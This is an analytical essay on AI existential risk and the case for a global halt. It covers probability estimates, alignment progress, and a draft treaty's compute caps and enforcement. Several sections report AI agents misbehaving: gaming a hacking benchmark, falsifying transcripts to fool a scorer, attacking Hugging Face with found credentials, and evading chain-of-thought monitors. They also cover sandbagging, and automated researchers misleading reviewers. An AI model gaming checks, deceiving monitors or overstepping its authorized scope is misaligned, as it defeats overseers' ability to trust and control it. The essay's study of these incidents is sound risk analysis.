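| Ban | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Alignment | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| Oversight | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Overall catastrophe estimate | 66% | 22% | 48% |
| Estimate if neither plateau happens | 81% | 30% | 72% |

Even the pessimist, who gives every story only a 10% chance, ends up well below 90%. If the stories are equally likely, an overall estimate of 90% requires giving each one only about a 2.6% chance. A conditional estimate of 90% requires less pessimism, since alignment and oversight could each have about a 5% chance. Cappelen and colleagues make the more modest claim that reasonable numbers make it hard to get the risk below about 5%.

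Each story also supports a different response. If a technical plateau is coming, nobody needs to prevent extinction, and safety researchers should work on smaller harms such as misinformation. People who expect alignment to save humanity should fund alignment research. Cappelen and colleagues also suggest treating AI systems well, perhaps even giving them rights, so that systems that don't share human goals have less reason to fight. People who expect oversight to save humanity need tools for detecting and disabling misaligned systems.

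Cappelen and colleagues think that AI accidents are one of the most plausible routes to a ban, so research that prevents accidents can make a ban less likely. In their example, a safety technology in 2030 stops an AI capable of destroying a small city. Because nothing happens, governments don't intervene, and by 2040 developers have built a stronger system that gets around the same technology and destroys humanity. Cappelen and colleagues don't conclude that people should let accidents happen. They want advocates to be ready to turn an accident into a ban, and they see some reason to prefer laws that make companies pay for damage over licenses that try to prevent it.

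Vredenburgh objects to relying on accidents because a regulator who enforced safety rules loosely, in the hope of a useful disaster, would be using its victims as a mere means. Cappelen and colleagues, replying to two other critics, write that they support neither causing accidents nor allowing them, only working hard for a ban once one has happened. Their example still gives supporters of a halt a reason to worry about some safety research that supporters of alignment would welcome.

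In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that anyone who estimates risk by ruling out ways to survive will overestimate it if the list is incomplete. One way to survive that the list could miss is a world with many superhuman AIs, none strong enough to take over because the others would stop it. People wouldn't be overseeing these AIs in any normal sense, and many of the AIs could be misaligned. Adding a catch-all story for everything else doesn't help, because nobody can estimate the chance of scenarios they haven't thought of. Dung therefore treats the result as an upper bound, and would get a lower bound by adding up the probabilities of specific stories of destruction.

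Cappelen and colleagues accept the many-AIs story as a fifth and agree that their method gives an upper bound, though they doubt the overestimate is very large. It could be large for some people. If the pessimist in the table gave the fifth story a 30% chance, their overall estimate would fall from 66% to 46%. MIRI's case for a halt relies partly on ruling out the alternatives, so it is open to a similar objection.

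### Do the stories fail together?

Cappelen and colleagues describe the challenges to their stories as "structurally independent", but later admit that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. Multiplying the stories' chances of failure doesn't require independence, because each chance is conditional on the earlier failures. But people have to estimate those conditional chances properly, and it is easy to slip into judging each story on its own.

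Suppose there is a 50% chance that powerful AI is easy to manage. If it is, alignment and oversight each have an 80% chance of working; otherwise, each has a 10% chance. Overall, each has a 45% chance of working, and someone who treats them as independent would put the chance that both fail at 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%. The correct figure is 42.5%, because a failure of alignment is evidence that powerful AI is hard to manage, so oversight is likely to fail too.

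*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies the same reasoning to alignment research itself. It compares seven alignment techniques against seven ways they can fail. Using several techniques at once adds protection only to the extent that they fail in different circumstances. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) similarly argues that the structural relations between the survival stories make doom more likely than it first appears.

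Dependence can also work in humanity's favor. If alignment is hard, early systems will probably misbehave more visibly, which could make governments more willing to impose a ban. A ban would then be most likely when alignment is hard, which is also when it is most needed.

### When pessimism about alignment spreads to the halt

Racing is a shared cause of a different kind, because it makes alignment less useful and a halt less likely. If Felix is right that developers won't cooperate enough to take known precautions, he should doubt that they would all agree to stop. Nora's view gives her no such reason for doubt, since she could think governments capable of agreeing to a treaty and still expect nobody to solve the technical problem. Colbourn put the risk at about 90% if anyone built AGI, but was "reasonably optimistic" that people could just stop building it.

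Suppose Nora and Felix both think a halt would cut the risk from 90% to 30%, but Nora gives a halt a 30% chance and Felix gives it 2%. Nora's overall estimate is then 72% and Felix's is about 89%. People with little hope of cooperation will therefore be overrepresented among those with the highest overall estimates, and they have the least reason to expect a halt. For both Nora and Felix, each extra percentage point of probability for a halt still raises the chance of survival by 0.6 points, but Felix should expect that point to take far more work to gain.

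Felix should still be more doubtful of a halt than Nora, but he needn't rule it out. He may be worried about a race between companies, which a single government can stop within its jurisdiction. A race between states is harder to stop. A halt might also be easier to check than a promise to be careful, since inspectors can look for large data centers more easily than they can judge whether a developer took enough care.

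People who blame institutions have a similar problem. Vredenburgh explains how even the precautionary principle, which tells governments to avoid choices that are likely enough to cause very serious harm, could fail to produce a ban. Each decision to develop a slightly better model adds too little risk to trigger the rule, although all of them together would. Cappelen and colleagues answer that governments should also count how each year of development makes another year of it more likely, but they concede that she is probably right about politics in practice.

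Some pessimism about alignment comes from pessimism about institutions. Yudkowsky thinks this civilization can't tell real alignment work from bogus work. Dai asked why, if that is so, MIRI should expect policymakers to recognize that Yudkowsky is right. The MIRI staff member replied that policymakers don't need to know how hard alignment is. They can more easily find out that nobody has solved it, that experts disagree about how to solve it, and that most leaders in the field see a serious chance of failure. That is a good answer for starting a halt, but to end one safely, officials would still have to judge whether somebody had solved alignment.

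Dai also warned that a campaign resting only on "alignment is hard" could lose its credibility within a few years if researchers seemed to make progress, even if it only looked real to most people. MIRI might then be unable to switch to other arguments, and people might distrust everyone else who had called for a pause. He suggested giving other reasons too, such as that people are not yet wise enough to be trusted with the power AI would give them, even if alignment succeeds.

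The MIRI staff member replied that MIRI also emphasizes other things, but that it should say what it believes and lose credibility if its predictions are wrong. The staff member would be "much less gung-ho" about government intervention without the premise that researchers won't solve alignment in time. Real progress on alignment would remove much of the staff member's reason for wanting a halt, but Dai would still put the chance of doom at about 50%.

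## Can alignment be solved before capable systems arrive?

Step 2 of the argument for a halt is that researchers will not solve alignment before systems more capable than people arrive. Nobody claims to have solved it yet. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". But he was describing the present, and step 2 is also a claim about the next few years, which is much harder to support.

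### What would count as solved

Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment from value alignment. A system with goal alignment tries to do what people ask. A system with value alignment also acts on good principles when its instructions are unclear or contradictory, or when it meets a situation unlike its training. He thinks value alignment matters more in the long run, and that future systems have to hold human values whether or not they believe they are being supervised. This is hard to test, because testing a system is a way of supervising it.

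Developers also need good reason to believe a method works before they rely on it. With a superintelligence, they would have to extrapolate from weaker systems or use a theory of how models behave in new situations. Pachocki writes that no satisfactory theory exists and that people are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

Michael Nielsen, a scientist and essayist, has a stricter standard. In a talk on why experts disagree about extinction risk, he argues that alignment is unstable even once somebody achieves it. Understanding reality as deeply as possible is a clear target, he says, while people have to agree on an AI's guardrails and keep revising them, so an unrestricted system will always be easier to build. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an open model to give far more help with pandemic agents. By this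 standard, an alignment technique is not enough unless something also stops other people from building systems without it. Step 2 concerns the narrower question of whether any developer could build a system smarter than people in time and have good reason to trust it.

### How much time is left

MIRI would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, but would be only "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for AI automating AI research run from 2028 to 2033. They think a feedback loop could then produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. Pachocki, relying on internal results, strongly expects the current pace of progress to continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of developing their successors. Paul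 Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, expects much faster gains within the next year or two as AI automates AI research, according to the introduction to his lectures in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026).

The main evidence for a slower pace is Anthropic's July 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5. Anthropic judged that the model was "not close to" substituting for its research scientists and engineers and did not reach the company's threshold for AI dramatically speeding up research. This is a judgment about one model by the company that sells it, and outsiders cannot check Pachocki's internal results either. Anthropic and Pachocki could both be right, since a model may do a lot of useful research work for years, or for only a few months, before it can replace the people directing it.

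Published estimates of the deadline range from next year to the 2040s. Solving alignment looks hopeless by next year but quite possible by 2045, unless the work takes several generations of researchers, as MIRI suspects it might. For shorter deadlines, the odds depend a lot on how badly present methods fail.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, gives an AI agent (a model that acts on a computer by itself) a program with a known security flaw. To pass, the agent must use the flaw to retrieve hidden data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the others, and unintentionally gave some of them impossible tasks.

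Many of these agents began looking for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software repository. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimated that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what had happened.

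Within hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task. But they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated to get its flag, so they spent much of their effort trying to fool it. They looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, an agent had made one command look like another, though only on a small scale. Some agents with little of their budget left ruined their own runs to gather information for the other agents.

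The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of this effort. The agents were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs that might show how the scorer worked. One agent found working login credentials on the internet, and later found a way to make Hugging Face's server return unrelated data. About 700 agents joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning about the scorer rather than stealing answers.

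The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as out of scope and unethical and joined it anyway. This weakens an earlier hopeful argument, that language models turned out to understand human values rather well. Understanding a rule did not make these agents follow it when breaking it seemed likely to help them score. They did follow some rules. Pachocki points out that they refrained from manipulating people to gain access, and Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, says that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

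People discovered this attack and could study it afterwards, so it was not a case of AI successfully evading oversight. The agents' cooperation is the most worrying feature for anyone who expects smarter systems. Together they reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, so a developer who tests one agent at a time may learn little about what a thousand of them will do together. It is unclear how often other models would behave like this, because nearly all the data came from one week and most of the activity came from a single, unusually persistent internal model. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's released model at the time, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

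In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra writes that the incident was far more severe than she had expected. She compares it with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, in which single agents edited tests or read answer files. Relative to that cheating, she writes, the attack "feels like it’s more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. She thinks that within six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of themselves running inside an AI company. She isn't sure there will be another warning this clear, because a later group might cover its tracks better.

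Nobody has a scale for measuring "50% of the way", and the remaining half could be harder. According to the introduction to his lectures, Christiano thinks the attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, but lacked the ambition to take over fully and didn't treat humans as obstacles. A commenter on Cotra's post suggests that "rogue agency" may be the wrong description for systems that were simply trying very hard to complete a task. That is little comfort if MIRI is right, because its argument doesn't depend on malice, only on a system that keeps pursuing a goal past whatever is in the way, which in July was a scorer.

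Anthropic had incidents of its own in cybersecurity evaluations. In July it rated the overall alignment risk from Opus 5 as very low. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm to "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after these disclosures. Both ratings cover present models, so they provide little evidence about a superintelligence. But if surprises in testing make a company revise its rating of existing models, it will have more trouble rating a system it understands less well.

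### Models that are harder to monitor

Wijk and colleagues could examine the agents' motives because current models write out much of their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. OpenAI has checked alignment mainly by monitoring the chain of thought, and the company tries not to train on its content so that a model has no direct incentive to hide anything there.

This method is getting weaker. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it considers better aligned than Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehavior about half as often as Sol. But it also reports that Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform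 without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

These two findings are hard to combine. If monitors caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehavior but only 40% of Astra's, Astra would get half as many flags even if both models misbehaved equally often. There is no sign of a gap that large, because the evasion showed up mainly when testers asked for it, and OpenAI's other alignment evaluations also favored Astra. But a drop in flags is weaker evidence of better behavior when a model is harder to monitor, and a successor will probably be even harder to monitor.

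Pachocki gives several causes. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. Transformer, an AI news site, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra could solve, without writing any reasoning, math problems that would take a human expert about half an hour. On that measure it beat Sol by an order of magnitude.

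Astra's design may also contribute to the loss of monitorability. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a new method that leaves part of its reasoning outside natural language. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited its use and accused the publication that broke the story of causing undue alarm. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a forum post, questions OpenAI's claim that the loss has mostly or entirely other causes. Developers could abandon the new method if it is the cause, at some loss of efficiency, but if the cause is general ability, every more capable model will have the problem.

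Pachocki still hopes to repair monitoring, for instance by training monitors that read a network's internal activity as well as its words. He expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit how fast AI can progress. That would favor alignment research if companies waited until they had that confidence.

### What automated researchers have achieved

The best recent evidence of progress comes from AI systems that do alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling the truth), power seeking and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

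For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score. Agents could build on one another's results. The score combined three to five public benchmarks so that neglecting any one of them brought the total to zero. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the benchmark questions, and the evaluation disqualified any method that clearly damaged the small model's general ability.

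On all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and, in almost all cases, to simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior. When the agents optimized for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, $150 an hour to propose methods. Each had up to eight hours, and together they produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents, which cost about $4 an hour, beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours. The conditions favored the agents, though, and Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly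 150 attempts, a selection that favors lucky scores as well as good methods.

The word "mitigate" in the title is also accurate, since the complete system closed only 23% to 29% of the gap to a perfect score in sycophancy runs that tested the setup itself. In most of the experiment, a strong model corrected far less capable models with 2 to 7 billion weights, which is the reverse of the situation people fear.

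One smaller experiment came closer to that situation. Claude Sonnet 5 worked to improve the alignment of an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, and using only about 2,400 training examples, it had raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. So a system can fix measurable failures in a slightly more capable one. However, the two models were only two points apart on a general capability index (156 and 158), and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

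### Handing the problem to AI

These results matter mostly because OpenAI plans to rely on such systems. Pachocki describes the plan as building an automated AI researcher, then "iterating with it on the alignment problem" with people still involved. In the general version, people make a first AI researcher safe enough to use. It helps them align a more capable successor and assess its safety, and the successor then does the same for the next system. People then only have to align the next system at each step, rather than align a superintelligence directly.

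MIRI objects that early AI systems may be too weak to solve alignment where people have failed, and that systems strong enough to solve it may not be trustworthy. The plan therefore needs a long enough period in which AI is good enough to help but still weak enough for people to check.

The reply to the first objection is that alignment involves a lot of ordinary work. Finding a training method that reduces sycophancy takes patience and many attempts more than genius, and agents that cost $4 an hour can make many attempts. In a discussion of Nielsen's talk, one commenter, who doesn't claim to know the odds, suggests that alignment theory might take 20 or 50 years without AI, but that with AI "years of progress can happen in months or weeks".

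Using AI to speed up alignment research is not enough, because AI will also speed up the research that makes systems more capable. Suppose that at today's pace alignment needs 20 years of work and superintelligence needs eight. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, superintelligence arrives in about ten months and alignment in two years. Alignment comes first only if its speed-up is more than two and a half times that of capability research. Chen and colleagues worry that capability research will speed up more, since it gets quick feedback while the harder alignment failures may appear only in tasks that last days. Companies could compensate by giving alignment most of the automated labor or by slowing capability research, and Pachocki recommends both.

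The second objection also has a partial answer, because people can use a worker they don't trust if they can check its work. Chen and colleagues had monitors read the agents' code and transcripts, and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. None of the methods they reported came from those attempts. In most of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer, for instance by disguising a plan that broke the rules. The monitors ran on Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so the 2.4% rate includes only cheating that a model of equal ability noticed. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. A more capable agent that did try would be much harder to catch, and the drop in Astra's monitorability suggests that later models will be better at avoiding detection.

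Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, think that automating alignment research could fail even if the AIs doing it are honest and capable. They list sabotage by a scheming AI as one danger. Another is that nobody finds a solution, but then people would know they had failed and could refuse to build the next system. Their main concern is errors that neither people nor AIs notice. Many questions in alignment research are fuzzy and hard to supervise, such as whether good behavior in tests will persist in a much more capable system. An AI could give a convincing but wrong answer, and developers would go ahead with false confidence.

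Developers can use a benchmark to measure whether a model has become less sycophantic, but no existing benchmark can show whether a superintelligence would act the same way once it no longer needed human approval. That is the main thing the plan has to establish, and Chen and colleagues deliberately avoid it. They chose failures with clear measurements because work on them is safer to automate.

### How far the optimists and pessimists differ

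The most confident optimists doubt that the danger is what pessimists think it is, and they don't usually predict that researchers will solve alignment. Yann LeCun, for example, regards centralized control of AI as the biggest danger, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). Carl Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, likewise worries more about people who use AI to oppress and kill others. Someone who agrees with them rejects step 3 and doesn't have to dispute step 2.

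People who accept the danger disagree largely about what present failures predict. Scher and colleagues take them as a sign that developers will not solve the harder problems in time either. Someone more hopeful could answer that developers learn from failures. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope and respecting security boundaries, the rules the agents broke in July. Engineering normally improves this way, and it can continue to do so as long as developers see the failures and survive them.

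Christiano accepts much of the pessimists' evidence. He calls current fixes "promising but partial" and, according to the introduction, finds that models sometimes respond to penalties for cheating by cheating more cleverly. Yet he puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. By takeover he means that humanity permanently loses power, even if nobody dies. He stresses that the number is subjective and that others might say 10% or 90%.

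Christiano's figure shows that someone can take the evidence of 2026 very seriously and still estimate below 90%. Present methods are not good enough for a superintelligence, and monitoring is getting worse as models get stronger. But a conditional estimate of 90% also requires being nearly certain that neither people nor automated researchers will find something better in the time left. No experiment so far comes close to settling that, and both the July attack and the agents' successes against known failures surprised people who work on the problem. Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now. He also leads the Alignment Research Center, which is working on a theoretical approach to alignment in case today's methods fail completely.

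## What would a global halt require, and how could it fail?

Step 4 of the argument for halting is that an effective worldwide halt would stop anyone from building a superintelligence. That depends on the halt's rules. The most detailed set so far is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. They thought it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but they called many of its numbers guesses and admitted that the political will didn't exist.

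### What the draft treaty would ban

The draft limits training compute because operations are fairly easy to count, while nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Signatories would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and allow runs below 10^22 without permission. For a run between those limits, a developer would first have to hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from the United States and China would each have to approve the run in writing at the site. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would be a sign of forbidden research.

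By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights of many, so those models can't be recalled. Existing models would therefore have a separate cap. People could keep using them but could not use more than 10^23 FLOP to train them further. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the main cap below the compute used for recent models such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They chose a low cap because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need, and better methods could reduce that amount. A technical body could exempt uses it considers safe, such as medical systems and self-driving cars, even above the cap.

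The United States and China would govern the system through an Executive Council, initially as its only members. The Council could act only by consensus, and either member could veto a decision of the technical body.

### Who has to take part

If the United States stopped alone, Scher and colleagues guess that it would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China stopped too but nobody else did, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Both guesses rest on a comparison of countries' models in October 2025, so they are estimates of how far behind the followers were, not of how long the world would have before a superintelligence. Catching up could take longer if followers have been relying on the leaders' work, or less time if researchers and money moved to countries that still allowed development.

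A halt needs nearly every country with a serious AI industry to take part. Most of them would have little bargaining power, because advanced AI chips depend on a handful of companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print them, and two or three companies dominate the special memory they use. Members of the treaty could trade chips with one another under supervision, while non-members would normally get neither chips nor the equipment to make them. That gives most countries a strong reason to join. The incentive is weaker for China, which is developing its own chip industry, but the treaty can't start without China anyway.

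Taiwan is a special difficulty because it makes most of the chips and China does not recognize it as a state. Scher and colleagues would copy Taiwan's existing arrangement for nuclear weapons. Taiwan is not a party to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts international inspections.

A member could leave with twelve months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. North Korea left the NPT and built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions that followed. If the United States or China wanted to leave, it is hard to see who could force either to surrender its data centers. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each government permanently shut off the other's chips, but left them out of the draft.

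### Finding and watching the chips

Limits on compute work only if inspectors know where the chips are. The draft would allow no more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would be unlikely to exceed the limit by accident. The table shows how quickly groups of chips could reach the thresholds at realistic speeds, and when Scher and colleagues expect governments to be monitoring those groups.

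| Chips (H100-equivalent) | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Difficulty of finding them | Watched from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Becoming difficult | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Difficult | Year 2 |
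| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | – | Never |

A data center with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can see the transmission lines that supply it. Inspectors might visit aluminum smelters, which use similar amounts of power, to check that nobody has secretly turned one into a data center. For smaller clusters, governments would rely on sales records, interviews with technicians, and whistleblowers, who would have a right to asylum. The draft's text gives countries 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, but the accompanying timetable is more realistic and allows two years for the smallest.

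Inspectors would also have to know what the chips are doing, since people could go on using existing models. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so a site with only slow cables could run a chatbot but not train a new one. Inspectors could also measure power use, install cameras and rerun some of the declared work to check that the results match. If they still couldn't be sure, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Chips with secure built-in usage reporting are probably two to five years away, so inspectors would at first have to be on site.

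### Why research would have to stop too

A cap on compute doesn't stop progress, because developers also find better methods. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need only 10^22 after about 4.2 years, since 3^4.2 is about 100. A developer could then train it in a week on 16 chips without telling anyone. To keep the same protection, governments would have to cut the 16-chip limit threefold each year, and it would reach a single chip in about two and a half years. After that, they would have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues aren't sure monitoring ordinary computers is possible and think it would be wrong in any case.

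The 4.2-year estimate depends heavily on the rate. With the factor of 2.5 that Colbourn used in 2023, the gap between the two thresholds would last five years, and with a factor of ten, only two. The rate that matters most for a halt is how fast the resources needed to match an existing model fall. That may well be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers know that the goal is reachable and can copy published methods and train on a stronger model's answers. So 4.2 years is probably an overestimate if research continues freely.

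Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2 on its own, as much as nearly two years of ordinary progress would. Steady improvement would give governments time to adjust the limits, but another jump might come without warning. A completely different approach to AI might need so few chips that the limits on them would hardly matter.

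For these reasons the draft bans some research outright. Nobody could work on substantially better ways to train general-purpose models, on training spread over many small sites, or on better AI chips. Countries would also have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching forbidden research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. To check compliance, the United States and China would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some former AI laboratories. This may be feasible because there are few key researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical, although about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences.

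If the ban slowed progress from a factor of 3 a year to 1.5, the gap between the thresholds would last about 11 years. To make it last 25, the yearly factor would have to fall to about 1.2. Scher and colleagues want to be ready for a halt of decades, so the ban would have to stop nearly all of the research, which thousands of people now do openly. The closest precedent is nuclear secrecy. Since 1946, American law has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that is constitutional, because in 1979 the government dropped the case that might have settled the question.

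The draft's checks on research mostly apply to people, but AI systems can now do some of the work, a problem that has grown since 2025. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of advancing AI much by themselves. They warned that if anyone trained a model that could, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training, which would require more invasive measures.

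That point now looks closer. Chen and colleagues' agents tested their ideas by training small models for about 30 minutes at a time. Even on all 16 permitted chips, 30 minutes of training uses about 1/350 of the compute at which monitoring begins. Agents could use the same method to look for ways to make models more capable instead of better behaved. Governments may still have some time, since Anthropic doesn't think Opus 5 could replace its researchers. But a treaty drafted today would need rules on running models, and inspectors would have to learn something about what people ask the models to do.

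### Two other designs

The 10^24 cap predates the draft. Miotti and Wasil (2023) proposed it in *Taking control*, just before the first international summit on AI safety, when a model at the cap would have been about the size of ChatGPT. If methods improved threefold a year, training at the cap was about nine times as efficient by late 2025. They would have adjusted the threshold over time to account for such progress, but they did not propose banning the research behind it.

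Miotti and Wasil would also have let one project go above the cap. This Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would be a secure laboratory with scientists from all the member countries. It could build more powerful systems once its researchers and world leaders had good evidence that it could do so safely. MAGIC would end the race above the cap because it would have no competitors there, but its members would have to trust whoever controlled it. Companies could work below the cap, though above a lower "danger threshold" they would have to show that a system was safe before developing it. Miotti and Wasil concede that experts don't know how to show this, so in practice development between the threshold and the cap might be almost as restricted as development above the cap.

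They also wanted governments to rehearse an emergency shutdown every few months, for instance by taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. They hoped one major country would introduce a national cap first and most major AI powers would sign a treaty within a year of the summit, but no such treaty followed.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre's plan would make some of the draft's trouble with running models easier to handle. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes hard caps on the compute used to run AI as well as to train it, so that no system could become too powerful or act too fast. Governments would enforce the caps by law and through security features in the chips, like those in modern phones. Developers would be strictly liable for harm from systems that combined high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence, with more lenient rules for weaker or more specialized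 tools.

Aguirre would start with oversight and liability at home and build toward international agreements, so his plan could begin without China. A cap on the computing power used to run AI would slow AI systems doing research as well as human researchers, but enforcing it well would require secure chips that don't exist yet. Liability could discourage companies from causing smaller disasters, but it is a poor deterrent against extinction because no one would be left to sue.

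### Secret projects

In a 2023 online debate about pausing AI, opponents predicted that a pause would drive development underground. Illegal laboratories would rent computers in countries outside the pause, and the researchers who cared least about safety would go to work for foreign companies, perhaps remotely. These opponents mostly had in mind a pause by a few Western countries, because they thought a global one very unlikely. Under the draft treaty, countries that didn't join would find it hard to buy chips, and each member would be responsible for residents who did forbidden work remotely for someone elsewhere.

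But chips already cross borders illegally. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. A hidden cluster of 10,000 could exceed the 10^24 FLOP limit in little more than a day, though the resulting model would be no better than existing ones. If AGI needed 10^28 FLOP, near the low end of Colbourn's guess, that cluster would take about 32 years with today's methods. If those methods became three times as efficient each year for five years, it would take about seven weeks.

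A secret project would depend more on doing research in secret than on hiding chips. A small, isolated team would struggle to keep pace with a whole field that publishes its results. The danger is greater if AI agents can do the work of the researchers such a team lacks.

The weakest limit is probably the one on further training of existing models. Sixteen chips would need two years to reach the 10^24 cap on new models, but only about ten weeks to reach the 10^23 cap on further training. A person with half a million dollars and a downloaded model could therefore break the rule without owning a cluster large enough to require registration. The danger would depend on how capable published models were when the halt began, so people who want a halt have a reason to want it early, before developers publish more capable models.

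Governments could hide much more than private groups. The draft gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence facilities, where a state would be most likely to put a secret project. Any member could request an inspection of a suspected site, but the Executive Council would have to approve it by consensus. Nothing in the draft stops the suspected country from voting, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own site. Each would have to rely on its own intelligence services and on the other's fear of being caught.

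Penalties would start with diplomatic measures, trade sanctions, frozen assets and visa bans. As a last resort, a member could sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware, and the Council would review the action afterwards. These threats might deter a small country, but neither the United States nor China could easily carry them out against the other. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty might fail, and that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project succeeding against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building a superintelligence themselves.

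### A sudden jump afterwards

Even a successful halt could make the years after it more dangerous. Computing power could accumulate during the pause and allow a sudden jump in capability when it ends, a problem known as compute overhang. Opponents of a pause pointed out in the 2023 debate that most proposals covered AI models but not the development of better hardware. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years. If that continued, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. Developers could then train much stronger models as soon as the pause ended, with little chance to correct mistakes along the way.

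At the growth rate that Colbourn assumed for effective compute, about 10.5 times a year, an improvement of 16 times equals about 14 months of progress, and 256 times equals about 28 months. A ten-year halt would end with a jump of just over one year's progress. If methods also improved despite the research ban, for instance by three years' worth of progress at a factor of 3 a year, the jump would be about two and a half years' progress. More chips would add to it. Such jumps would be worrying in a single training run, but people would have had ten years to prepare.

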